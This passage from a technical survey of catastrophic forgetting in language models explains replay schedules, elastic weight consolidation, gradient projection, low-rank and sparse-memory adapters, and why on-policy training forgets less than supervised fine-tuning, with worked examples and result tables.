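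In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated more than ten years of model updates. They pretrained a three-billion-parameter model on web pages from May 2013, then updated it on 113 later monthly collections in turn. Half of each month's tokens came from new pages, and the other half came in equal parts from all earlier months. With a peak learning rate that fell from month to month, this mix nearly matched the loss of models retrained from scratch about every two years, using 2.6 times less compute. Changing only the optimizer or adding a penalty to the loss did not prevent enough forgetting. Giving all months equal shares, including the current one, left too little room for new data, because the current month would supply less than 1% of the tokens by the last update.

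Replay made these models worse on some fast-changing subjects, such as the programming library PyTorch, but helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a more stable library. When the right answer has changed, old examples can teach the model an outdated one.

### How much old data is enough

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the effect of replay in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They used five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, 12 kinds of text and up to 30 million tokens of new data. In each run, they took the model at the point where its loss on held-out new text was lowest. This formula fitted the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning:

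L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E.

L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with model size. Replaying pretraining data has the same effect in the formula as making the model larger.

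For scientific papers from arXiv, the constants are A = 1,523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. Setting p to 1% multiplies N by 6.44, which makes the middle term about four times smaller. For a model with 109 million parameters and 30 million new tokens, the predicted rise in loss falls from 0.36 to 0.14. Raising p to 5% lowers the predicted rise only to 0.09.

The benefit of replay depends on the text. By the same calculation, 1% replay halves the middle term for Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining data, and reduces it by a factor of 28 for a set of mathematics problems unlike that data.

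The fit's average error was 0.49%. When Bethune and colleagues fitted the constants only to smaller models and datasets, the error in predicting the loss for larger ones was 0.83%. These are percentages of the total loss, most of which was there before fine-tuning, so the relative error in predicting the forgetting itself is larger.

The rule of thumb that 1% replay is enough applies to short fine-tuning runs. One run needed only about 600,000 tokens of old text. In longer runs with very little old text, the model trained on the same passages many times and overfitted to them. In the German experiment, with thousands of times more new data, 1% replay left a rise of 0.66.

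Larger models also benefit from replaying more than a small amount of old data. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a model with six billion parameters trained on English, French and German in turn. Its average loss across the three languages was 1.47 without replay, 1.08 with 25% replay and 0.97 with 50%.

Replaying a fixed share of old data uses some of the training on knowledge that is not at risk of being forgotten. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the share according to measured forgetting. It scores each old passage by how much the model's loss on it has risen since training began, and each new passage by the gap between the model's current loss and that of a reference copy already trained on the new data. At each step, the method scores twice as many passages as the batch can hold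 and trains on the half with the highest scores. Replay therefore starts at zero and increases as the model forgets.

On legal text, a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way learned as much as with a fixed 10% share, but its general loss rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and its performance on general tasks dropped by an average of 4.9 points instead of 6.7. The comparison matched training tokens but not total compute, since the method also has to train the reference copy and score the passages.

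Replay can even improve performance on the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found in small-scale experiments that models without replay would have needed up to 1.87 times as much new data to reach the same loss. With an eight-billion-parameter model, replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by 2% on questions in Basque. Replay helped most when pretraining had contained little of the new kind of data. Bethune and colleagues also found that old data can reduce overfitting when new examples are scarce.

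### When the old data is unavailable

Most developers of openly released models do not publish their pretraining data. Someone who fine-tunes such a model can replay a similar public dataset or text generated by the model itself. Marek and colleagues tested a simple form of self-generated replay:

1. Before the new training begins, save a frozen copy of the model.
2. Give the copy only the token that marks the start of a text, and sample one token after another until the sequence reaches a set length. Repeat this to build up a varied collection.
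3. During training, compute the usual loss on the new examples and a second loss on the generated text. The second can be the ordinary next-token loss or the KL divergence D(P‖Q), where P is the frozen copy's prediction for the next token and Q is the current model's.
4. Multiply the second loss by a chosen strength, add it to the first and update the current model.
5. Before the next task, freeze a new copy and generate new text.

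On generated text, the two versions of the second loss have the same gradient on average. The KL version is less noisy because it compares the probabilities of all possible tokens, while the next-token loss uses only the sampled token. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) describes a similar recipe with 300 generated sequences of up to 384 tokens per task.

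Marek and colleagues first trained a tiny model on four tasks with numbers, such as adding and sorting, and found that self-generated replay eliminated forgetting. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chatbot with about a billion parameters, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. With the KL loss, the model kept almost all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, whether it replayed generated text or a public substitute for the original data. But using the next-token loss on the substitute caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn yet another distribution.

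Replaying substitute data with the next-token loss does not always do harm. Thede and colleagues replayed another developer's pretraining data while training Qwen models, which reduced the drop on general tasks by 43–60% compared with no replay. On these tasks, their method's advantage over replaying a fixed share of data was smaller than when they had the original data.

Generated samples also have to cover enough of what the model can do. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, prompted a frozen copy with descriptions of old tasks and had it write questions and answers. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model on C-STANCE, which involves classifying opinions in Chinese posts, and tested it on four other tasks not included in the replay. Accuracy on these tasks fell by 4.3 points without replay and by 4.0 when the replay covered one task. It rose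 by 1.1 points when generated replay covered four tasks, about the same as with real examples.

Average accuracy can stay the same even when a model forgets. In another run without replay, it hardly changed because 3.6% of answers went from right to wrong while about as many went from wrong to right. Smaller models also forgot more. After training on medical questions with generated replay, the four-billion-parameter model still correctly answered 96% of the questions it had previously got right on the four other tasks, compared with 89% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

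Self-generated replay cannot restore knowledge that the model has already lost, because the frozen copy no longer has it either. It also does not add capacity to the model, and the heavily trained small model described earlier still lost English as it learned Spanish. Most of Marek and colleagues' experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, so the evidence for large models is limited.

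### Timing replay by how far the weights move

Most methods replay old data at a constant rate, although forgetting is not constant. In *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang et al., ACL 2026), a model's loss on old tasks rose by 0.0023 per step over the first 60 steps of learning a new task, and by 0.0003 per step after 240 steps.

Their method therefore replays often at first and then less and less, like review schedules for memorising vocabulary. It measures time by changes in the weights, because the same number of steps can change a model a lot or very little. The distance for one step is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The total distance over the first 24 steps of a task counts as one "day", and the model replays old data after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days, and so on. Each time, it trains on a buffer with 2% of the data from every earlier task. A penalty also keeps the weights close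 to their values at the end of the previous task, and it is stronger when the weights have recently been changing fast.

The table gives results for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on SuperNI, a series of 15 language tasks. All figures are in points.

| Method | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 8.2 | −27.4 |
| Ordinary mixed replay | 34.6 | −14.1 |
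| VBM, an earlier method with spaced replay | 41.3 | −3.7 |
| FOREVER | 42.1 | −2.9 |
| Training on all tasks together | 48.2 | – |

Across three benchmarks, the average gain over VBM was 1.2 points. The advantage also held for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

Further tests on one task order measured the effect of each part of the method. The full version scored 42.5. Measuring days in training steps instead of weight changes lowered the score to 41.3, and removing the penalty lowered it to 39.9. Replaying the same amount of data at equal intervals gave a score of 40.9. Buffer size mattered more than any of these choices, since keeping 50% of the old data instead of 2% raised the score to 46.4. Good timing therefore helps most when a developer can keep only a few examples.

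### The costs of keeping old data

Storing old data is rarely the main obstacle in fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 training examples per task, so their 2% buffer held only 20 from each. Bethune and colleagues' 600,000 tokens would take up a few megabytes. Continual pretraining needs far more storage, and the monthly updates in TiC-LM require access to every earlier collection.

Developers may not be allowed to keep old data for replay. Chen and colleagues point out that privacy rules or access restrictions may make the original examples unavailable, and a licence may allow use only for a limited time. Li and colleagues note that removing expired data is less of a problem when replay makes up a smaller share of training. Using generated text avoids storing the originals, but it does not guarantee privacy, because language models can reproduce passages from their training data.

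The amount of compute needed depends on whether replay replaces new examples or is added to them. Cho and colleagues tested replacement with a fixed total of 256 examples, of which 59 were replay examples with generated answers. The largest accuracy drop on any other task shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.2 points to 0.5. To keep all the new examples, a developer has to train for 1/(1 − p) times as many steps, where p is the replay share. That means about 1% more steps at a share of 1%, a third more at 25%, and twice as many at 50%. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend trying several shares in short runs first, because the differences between them appear very early in training.

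## Limiting which weights change

Replay reduces forgetting by training on old data again. Developers can also restrict how the weights change, so that new training preserves what the old tasks depend on. Some methods penalise changes to important weights, some remove the parts of each update that would harm old tasks, and others train only a small set of new weights. Most of these methods need no old examples during the new training.

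### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived the method from Bayes' rule. Suppose a network with weights θ has learned task A and now trains on task B. If the two datasets are independent,

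log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on B. The second is the prior, which describes how probable each setting of the weights was after task A. It contains all the information about the weights that A's data provided, so training on B doesn't require that data.

The exact prior is too complex to compute for a neural network, so EWC approximates it around the old solution θ*. The slope there is zero, which leaves the curvature as the main term:

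log p(θ | A) ≈ constant − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ F (θ − θ*).

F is the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum it equals the curvature of the loss, but computing it takes only ordinary gradients. Reversing the signs turns the prior into a quadratic penalty, with a strength λ that the developer chooses:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) (θ − θ*)ᵀ F (θ − θ*).

The matrix has one entry for every pair of weights. A network with a million weights would need 10¹² entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore kept only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight:

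L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

In practice, the method works as follows:

1. Finish training on task A and save a copy of the weights.
2. For each old example, compute the gradient of the log-probability of every answer the model could give, and square it weight by weight. Average the squares over the answers, using the model's own probabilities, and then over the examples. The result for weight i is Fᵢ.
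3. Train on task B with the penalty added to the loss.

Training has to hold three numbers for each weight: its current value, its old value and its importance.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task but kept the network from learning the second well. With EWC, it learned both. They then trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, counting human-level play as one point per game. The total stayed below one without EWC. With it, the network learned several games but scored less than ten separate networks would have.

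To look for the cause of this gap, they added noise to a network trained on one game, changing only the weights that the Fisher diagonal indicated had no effect on its output. The score should have stayed the same, but it fell, so the method had marked some weights as unimportant when they were not.

### What the diagonal leaves out

The earlier two-weight example shows what goes wrong when EWC keeps only the diagonal. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and starts with weights (0.5, 0.5), which solve task A by giving 1 for the input (1, 1). Task B requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 0), and only the weights (0, 1) solve both tasks.

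The loss on A is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so all four entries of its curvature matrix are 2. If the weights change by d₁ and d₂, the full penalty is

(λ/2)(2d₁² + 4d₁d₂ + 2d₂²) = λ(d₁ + d₂)².

This is zero whenever one weight falls by as much as the other rises, so the weights can move from (0.5, 0.5) along the direction (−1, +1) to (0, 1) without penalty. Training with the full matrix reaches that solution for any positive λ.

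The diagonal penalty lacks the middle term, so it is λ(d₁² + d₂²) and penalizes any change to either weight. Changing w₂ would not help with task B, so w₂ stays at 0.5, and w₁ settles at 0.5λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the weights end at (0.25, 0.5), and the model outputs 0.75 instead of 1 on task A and 0.25 instead of 0 on task B. Changing λ only moves error from one task to the other, since the two errors always add up to 0.5.

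Real networks also have many such interactions. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) used a network small enough that they could compute the full Fisher matrix. Its similarity to its own diagonal was about 0.09, where 1 means the two are proportional. EWC forgot less than unprotected training, and using the full matrix reduced forgetting further.

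Keeping part of the matrix helps. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) keeps the interactions between weights in the same layer, approximating each layer's block of the matrix by a product of two much smaller matrices. The resulting network averaged over 90% accuracy across 50 shuffled-digit tasks, nearly matching one trained on all the tasks together and outperforming diagonal methods. A single direction may sometimes be enough. In the two-weight example, the vector (1, 1) determines the whole matrix, and *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a similar one-direction approximation for diffusion models, which generate images.

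The diagonal also describes whole layers poorly. In the example, the curvature is 4 along (1, 1) and 0 along (−1, +1), but the diagonal entries are both 2, as they would be for a loss that curved equally in all directions. In *Layers Matter*, Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026) prove that the steepest curvature in a layer can be up to *n* times the average diagonal entry, where *n* is the number of weights in the layer. In six pretrained image networks, the steepest curvature of the most sensitive layer was 22 to 195 times that of the least sensitive.

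Moser and colleagues found that early layers were the most sensitive, so they recommend protecting those layers strongly and letting later ones change. This may not apply to language models, since Han and colleagues' Korean model forgot more when they froze its bottom layers.

### Why EWC often disappoints

The missing interactions are only part of the explanation. The penalty approximates the old loss near the old solution and becomes less accurate as the weights move away. It also cannot train a model to tell old classes from new ones. De Haan and colleagues trained a network on five pairs of digits and then tested whether it could choose among all ten. EWC reached 19.8% accuracy, compared with 19.3% for unprotected training and 71.1% for a method that replayed 200 stored examples. In a two-task version of the test, even EWC with the full Fisher matrix failed. Each new image lowers the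 old classes' scores differently, and the penalty cannot cancel this effect because it depends only on the weights.

Some poor results come from how researchers compute the Fisher diagonal. Many implementations use only the right answer in step 2, instead of all the answers the model could give. In the two-weight example, the model already answers A correctly, so the gradient for the right answer is zero. Both weights would then get zero importance, and EWC would protect neither.

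van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several versions on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks. Accuracy was 69.5% without EWC and 84.9% with the exact diagonal. The most common shortcut, which squares the summed gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient, gave 83.4%. Exact calculation on only 500 old examples gave 84.6% and took about as long as the shortcut. The best λ also differed by orders of magnitude between versions, so copying it from another paper can ruin the result.

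In large language models, EWC can be worse than no protection. The table shows average final scores out of 100 from *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with adapters and updated all the weights of the older, smaller GPT-2. Concept-1K has ten tasks, and the selection from TRACE has seven, including summarisation and code completion.

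| Method | Llama, Concept-1K | Llama, TRACE | GPT-2, Concept-1K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 13.8 | 36.5 | 5.9 |
| EWC | 13.3 | 22.7 | 0.1 |
| Replay | 13.6 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| Attribution-guided updates | 16.4 | 42.0 | 7.9 |

Liu and colleagues attribute EWC's weak results to poor Fisher estimates. But on TRACE, EWC scored zero on the last task, while sequential fine-tuning scored 39.6. Forgetting cannot explain the zero, because no training followed that task. The penalty or its settings probably prevented the model from learning the task.

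### Attribution-guided updates

The method in the table's last row measures importance differently. Liu and colleagues first fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task. For each example the copy gets right, they trace the score of the predicted token backward through the network and assign every weight a share of it. Averaging the largest shares gives each weight an importance between 0 and 1. When the model later learns a new task, they multiply each weight's gradient by one minus its highest importance on any earlier task, so a weight with an importance of 0.9 keeps a tenth of its gradient.

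The advantage was clearest with Llama. With GPT-2, the method was best on five of the ten tasks and tied on a sixth, and its average was only slightly above replay's. The method also requires an extra round of training and attribution for every task.

Like EWC's diagonal, these scores treat each weight separately. Scaling gradients could not solve the two-weight example, because task B's gradient for w₂ is zero and scaling leaves it at zero. Adam's rescaling would also largely cancel a gradient reduction that stays constant throughout a task.

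### Projecting the gradient

Gradient projection works with directions in the space of all weights instead of one weight at a time. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced an early version, gradient episodic memory (GEM), together with their accuracy table. GEM stores examples of old tasks but uses them to check each update instead of training on them:

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of new examples, and a gradient g_k on the stored examples of each old task k.
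2. If g has no negative dot product with any g_k, the gradients do not conflict, so use g as it is.
3. Otherwise, replace g with the closest vector that has no negative dot product with any g_k.

With a single old task A, the replacement is

g′ = g − [(g · g_A) / (g_A · g_A)] g_A.

In the two-weight example, the first step on task B moved the weights to (0.4, 0.5). A's gradient there is (−0.2, −0.2) and B's is (0.8, 0), so the fraction is −0.16/0.08 = −2 and g′ is (0.4, −0.4). Subtracting g′ moves the weights along (−1, +1), the direction that the full curvature matrix leaves free. Further steps lead to (0, 0.9), where the weights solve B and give an output of 0.9 on A. The remaining error on A comes from the first step, when A's gradient was zero and GEM therefore left B's gradient unchanged.

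GEM needs memory for the stored examples and for one gradient per old task, and each gradient is as large as the model. For a model with seven billion parameters and two bytes per number, a gradient takes up 14 gigabytes, so the gradients for ten old tasks would take up 140 gigabytes. A later version, A-GEM, replaces them with a single gradient averaged over all the old tasks.

Other successors store directions instead of examples. A linear layer's gradient on any example is a multiple of that example's input, so a method can save the main input directions of old tasks and remove the part of each new gradient that lies along them. In the example, the method would save (1, 1). B's first gradient, (1, 0), would become (0.5, −0.5), and training would reach (0, 1) exactly.

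Saving more directions takes more memory and leaves fewer directions for new learning. A layer with 4,096 inputs has at most 4,096 independent directions. Storing them all would take about 16.8 million numbers, the same as the number of weights in a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, and would leave no direction for new learning. The two-weight model reaches this limit after two tasks, because protecting both (1, 1) and (1, 0) prevents any further change.

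*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) combines projection with Fisher information. The method keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so the matrix's storage grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of weights.

### Low-rank adapters

An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It replaces a layer's weight matrix W with

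W + BA,

where B has as many rows as W, A has as many columns as W, and the two share a small inner dimension r, called the rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, B and A have 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the original number. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Afterward the developer can add BA to W, and the model runs as fast as before.

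Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. But while the adapter is active, it affects how the model processes every input, and nothing in the formula prevents changes that harm old abilities. The low rank limits the number of independent directions in which the weights can change, but not the size of the change.

LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less, according to a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues cited in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025). Lin and colleagues' own results suggest that learning less is not the only reason LoRA forgets less. They taught a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 trivia facts at various learning rates and measured the overlap between its answers and the right ones on a scale from 0 to 1. When LoRA reached 0.58 on the new facts, its score on NaturalQuestions,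 a separate set of factual questions, fell from 0.14 to 0.09. Full fine-tuning reached a similar 0.56 on the new facts, but its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.05.

These runs used plain gradient descent. With a version of Adam, both methods learned more but also forgot much more. The NaturalQuestions score fell by 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning, so LoRA can still cause catastrophic forgetting.

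EWC can protect a LoRA adapter. In *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one shared adapter on a series of image tasks, adding it to the model's weights after each task. They applied the penalty to the product of the adapter's two matrices, because a weight's change depends on both. On CIFAR-100, final accuracy was 83.0% without a penalty, 86.4% with separate penalties on the two matrices and 87.9% with the penalty on their product. The model had to choose among all the classes it had learned, and EWC failed in that setting in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. However, this model started from a pretrained image transformer, and its accuracy was already high without a penalty.

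### Separate adapters and added experts

A developer can also train a new adapter for each task and leave the earlier ones unchanged. If the task is always known, the system can load the right adapter and forget nothing. Separate networks also prevent forgetting, but they need far more storage. Adapter storage still grows with every task. For a model with 494 million parameters, a rank-16 adapter on all the main layers has about 9 million, so about 55 adapters would take up as much space as the model.

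Separate adapters also limit how much one task can help another, and the system has to choose among them when nobody specifies the task. A wrong choice can look like forgetting even though every adapter is intact. Liu and colleagues describe two approaches to this problem. SAPT learns to select adapters with an attention mechanism. LoRAMoE keeps the original model fixed and adds several LoRA adapters as "experts". In such a design, a small network called a router gives each expert i a weight gᵢ(x) that depends on the input x, and the layer computes

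Wx + Σ gᵢ(x) BᵢAᵢx.

Mixing experts lets a model use what it learned on one task for related tasks. But if training on later tasks also updates the router, the router can start sending old inputs to the wrong experts, so it needs protection too. Chen and colleagues rate the storage needs of added modules as medium, between those of replay and penalties, and note that the modules slow the model slightly.

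### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Sparse memory fine-tuning takes the idea of many small experts much further. Before pretraining their model, Lin and colleagues replaced its middle feed-forward layer with a memory of one million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of trainable numbers. The layer turns each token's internal representation into a query, finds the keys that match it best and outputs a weighted sum of their values. It has four sets of queries, called heads, and each reads 32 slots per token.

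Because a token reads so few slots, an update can change some of them without affecting most other inputs. Some slots, however, serve general purposes such as grammar, and training all the slots that a batch reads still causes forgetting. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses much more than ordinary text does:

1. Before the new training, run the model on 1,000 random batches of general web text and record which slots each batch reads.
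2. For each new batch, count how often the model reads each slot.
3. Score each slot with a formula from document search called TF-IDF. The score is the slot's share of all reads in the new batch, multiplied by log(1,001 / (n + 1)), where n is the number of general batches that read the slot.
4. Update the values of the highest-scoring slots, and keep every other weight in the model fixed for that step.

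For example, a slot that gets 1% of the reads and appears in 9 of the 1,000 general batches scores 0.01 × log(1,001 / 10) = 0.046. A slot that gets 5% of the reads but appears in all 1,000 batches scores 0.05 × log(1,001 / 1,001) = 0.

In the trivia experiment, each batch contained paraphrases of a single fact, and the method updated 500 slots at a time. It learned the facts at least as well as the other methods, and its NaturalQuestions score fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. Forgetting was worse when the same number of slots were chosen only by how often the model read them while processing the batch, without a comparison with general text.

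Lin and colleagues also trained the model on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, updating 10,000 slots at a time. All three methods could reach the same accuracy on questions about the passages, and sparse memory fine-tuning again caused much less forgetting.

Part of the advantage came from the optimizer, because the sparse method used plain gradient descent while the others used a version of Adam. When all three used the same version of Adam, the sparse method still forgot less at similar levels of learning. Both experiments tested factual recall, which a system can also handle by looking up documents. Lin and colleagues leave reasoning and coding to future work.

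### Protection and room to learn

Most existing models have no memory layers. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added them alongside three of the feed-forward layers in an already trained chatbot with half a billion parameters. They first trained the new layers on general chatbot responses and then on 60,000 medical exam questions, updating at most 512 of the 16,384 slots in each layer per step.

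The table shows accuracy in per cent on the exam questions and on general trivia. The last column shows perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Method | Medical exam | Trivia | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

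Sparse updates preserved the old abilities almost completely, but the model gained only 2.5 points on the exam, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. The result in the table uses a new scoring rule based on KL divergence. With Lin and colleagues' TF-IDF rule, the same design gained 0.2 points, or 2.5 if training could also adjust how strongly each memory layer affected the output. Replacing the original layers instead of adding to them gave worse results on every measure than the version in the table.

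The two studies differ in model size and kind of task, among other things, so it is unclear why the sparse method matched the other methods in one study but fell behind them in the other. Pretraining with the memory layers in place may have helped, since Gupta and colleagues' model had only a short time to learn to use them.

Every method here has a setting that trades new learning against protection of old knowledge, such as λ in EWC, the rank and learning rate in LoRA, or the number of slots in sparse memory. Comparing methods at one setting each can therefore mislead. Lin and colleagues varied these settings and plotted new learning against forgetting. For most methods, forgetting rose with learning up to a point, beyond which stronger updates reduced learning and increased forgetting. The sparse method gave the best combinations of learning and retention in their test. Zheng, Zhang and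 colleagues' penalty also protected old knowledge with little loss of new learning, raising their measure of stability from 87.6 to 94.5 while plasticity fell from 98.9 to 98.0.

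## Learning from the model's own outputs

The source of the training examples also affects how much a model forgets. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or another model usually write the example answers in advance. On-policy training, which is usual in reinforcement learning, instead uses outputs from the current model. Studies since 2025 have found that on-policy training often causes much less forgetting than SFT, even without replay or limits on weight changes.

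### Choosing among correct answers

Suppose a base model has two correct answers to a question, which it gives with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10, and a wrong answer with probability 0.60. Training should remove the wrong answer, but it can divide the probability between the correct ones in many ways. Keeping their 3:1 ratio gives 0.75 and 0.25. If π₀ is the base model and π the new one, the KL divergence is then

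D(π‖π₀) = 0.75 ln(0.75/0.30) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.10) = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92.

A model that always gives the rarer correct answer is also right every time, but its divergence is ln(1/0.10) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

SFT can lead to either result, depending on the examples. If the examples always use the rarer answer, the model learns to do the same. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers equally and can only reinforce answers that the model already gives, so the trained model tends to stay closer to the base model.

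Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove an idealised version of this claim in *RL's Razor*. They treat reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward as two repeated steps: sample answers from the current model and keep the correct ones, then fit the model to those. Under their conditions, training converges to the policy with the lowest D(π‖π₀) among achievable policies that are always correct. In the example, this policy is the 0.75/0.25 split.

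Real networks do not meet these conditions exactly. If each answer had its own adjustable score, the first gradient step would raise the score of the more common correct answer three times as much as that of the rarer one, so the ratio would change. But even if the model ended up always giving the more common answer, its divergence would be only ln(1/0.30) = 1.20.

### Comparing the trade-offs

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter chatbot, to solve maths problems, answer chemistry questions and use software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter robot policy, to pick up a can in simulation. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the maths answers, GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and another robot policy supplied the demonstrations. For reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on success, with no penalty for moving away from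 the base model. They trained the language models with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

The researchers trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. They measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, and in the robot policy on opening and closing drawers. With reinforcement learning, old abilities hardly changed as performance on the new task improved. With SFT, improvement came with substantial forgetting, especially in maths, where even small gains meant considerable losses of old abilities. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with better general abilities but still lost them as they learned chemistry through SFT.

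### KL divergence as a predictor

The researchers needed hundreds of training runs to find out what determines forgetting, so they used a very small network. It first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. In this second stage, it only had to tell even digits from odd ones, so any even label counted as correct for an even digit. For SFT, the labels followed an arbitrary rule, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

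The best predictor of forgetting was D(π₀‖π), measured on inputs from the new task. A developer can compute it without any old data. Forgetting followed the same curve for both training methods, and a quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation (R² = 0.96). In the language models, R² was 0.71.

The predictor uses D(π₀‖π), with the base model first, whereas the theorem uses the opposite direction of KL divergence. In the three-answer example, D(π₀‖π) is infinite for any model that never gives the wrong answer, but real models always assign that answer some probability. If that probability is 1%, the divergence is 2.09 for a model that preserves the 3:1 ratio between the correct answers, and 3.46 for a model that gives the rarer correct answer 98.5% of the time and the more common one 0.5%.

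In the small network, D(π‖π₀), the direction used in the theorem, predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of weight change did much worse, with R² values from 0.34 to 0.58. One of the measures that reached 0.58 was weight change scaled by Fisher information, which is close to what elastic weight consolidation penalises.

The correlation alone could not rule out that some other feature of reinforcement learning prevented forgetting, so the researchers constructed "oracle" labels for SFT. For each image, they took the base model's probabilities for the labels with the right parity, rescaled them to add up to one, and sampled the training labels from them. Of all the distributions that give only correct labels, this one is closest to the base model. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with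 reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. In this setting, forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned, not on the training algorithm.

The oracle is available only because the task has ten possible labels. Nobody can list every correct answer to an open-ended question, so on-policy training is a practical way to approximate the same result. It is unclear why a large divergence on the new task harms performance on old ones. In the small network, updates that caused more divergence also tended to point in directions that raised the loss on clothing, which fits the gradient interference described earlier.

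### Imitating another model

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in four Llama and Qwen chatbots with up to eight billion parameters. For SFT, the models imitated answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama in percentage points. "Loss" is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, so a negative value is an improvement.

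| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The SFT data contained only correct answers, so wrong examples cannot explain the damage. A correct answer from another model can still differ from the student's usual answers in wording, length and reasoning. SFT trains the student to reproduce all of these features, whether or not they matter for the task.

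Training on a model's own answers does not prevent forgetting if the answers are out of date. In another test, Chen, Razin and colleagues sampled answers once from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. After training on general knowledge this way, the smallest Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it imitated the larger model and 0.3 with GRPO. In the three-answer example, fitting the base model's correct answers exactly would give the 0.75/0.25 split, so the example does not predict this forgetting. A network that trains repeatedly on a fixed set of samples may overfit to them instead.

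When the models generated new answers before each pass through the data, they reached about the same accuracy on the new task as with ordinary SFT, or higher, with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than generating new answers at every step, as reinforcement learning usually does.

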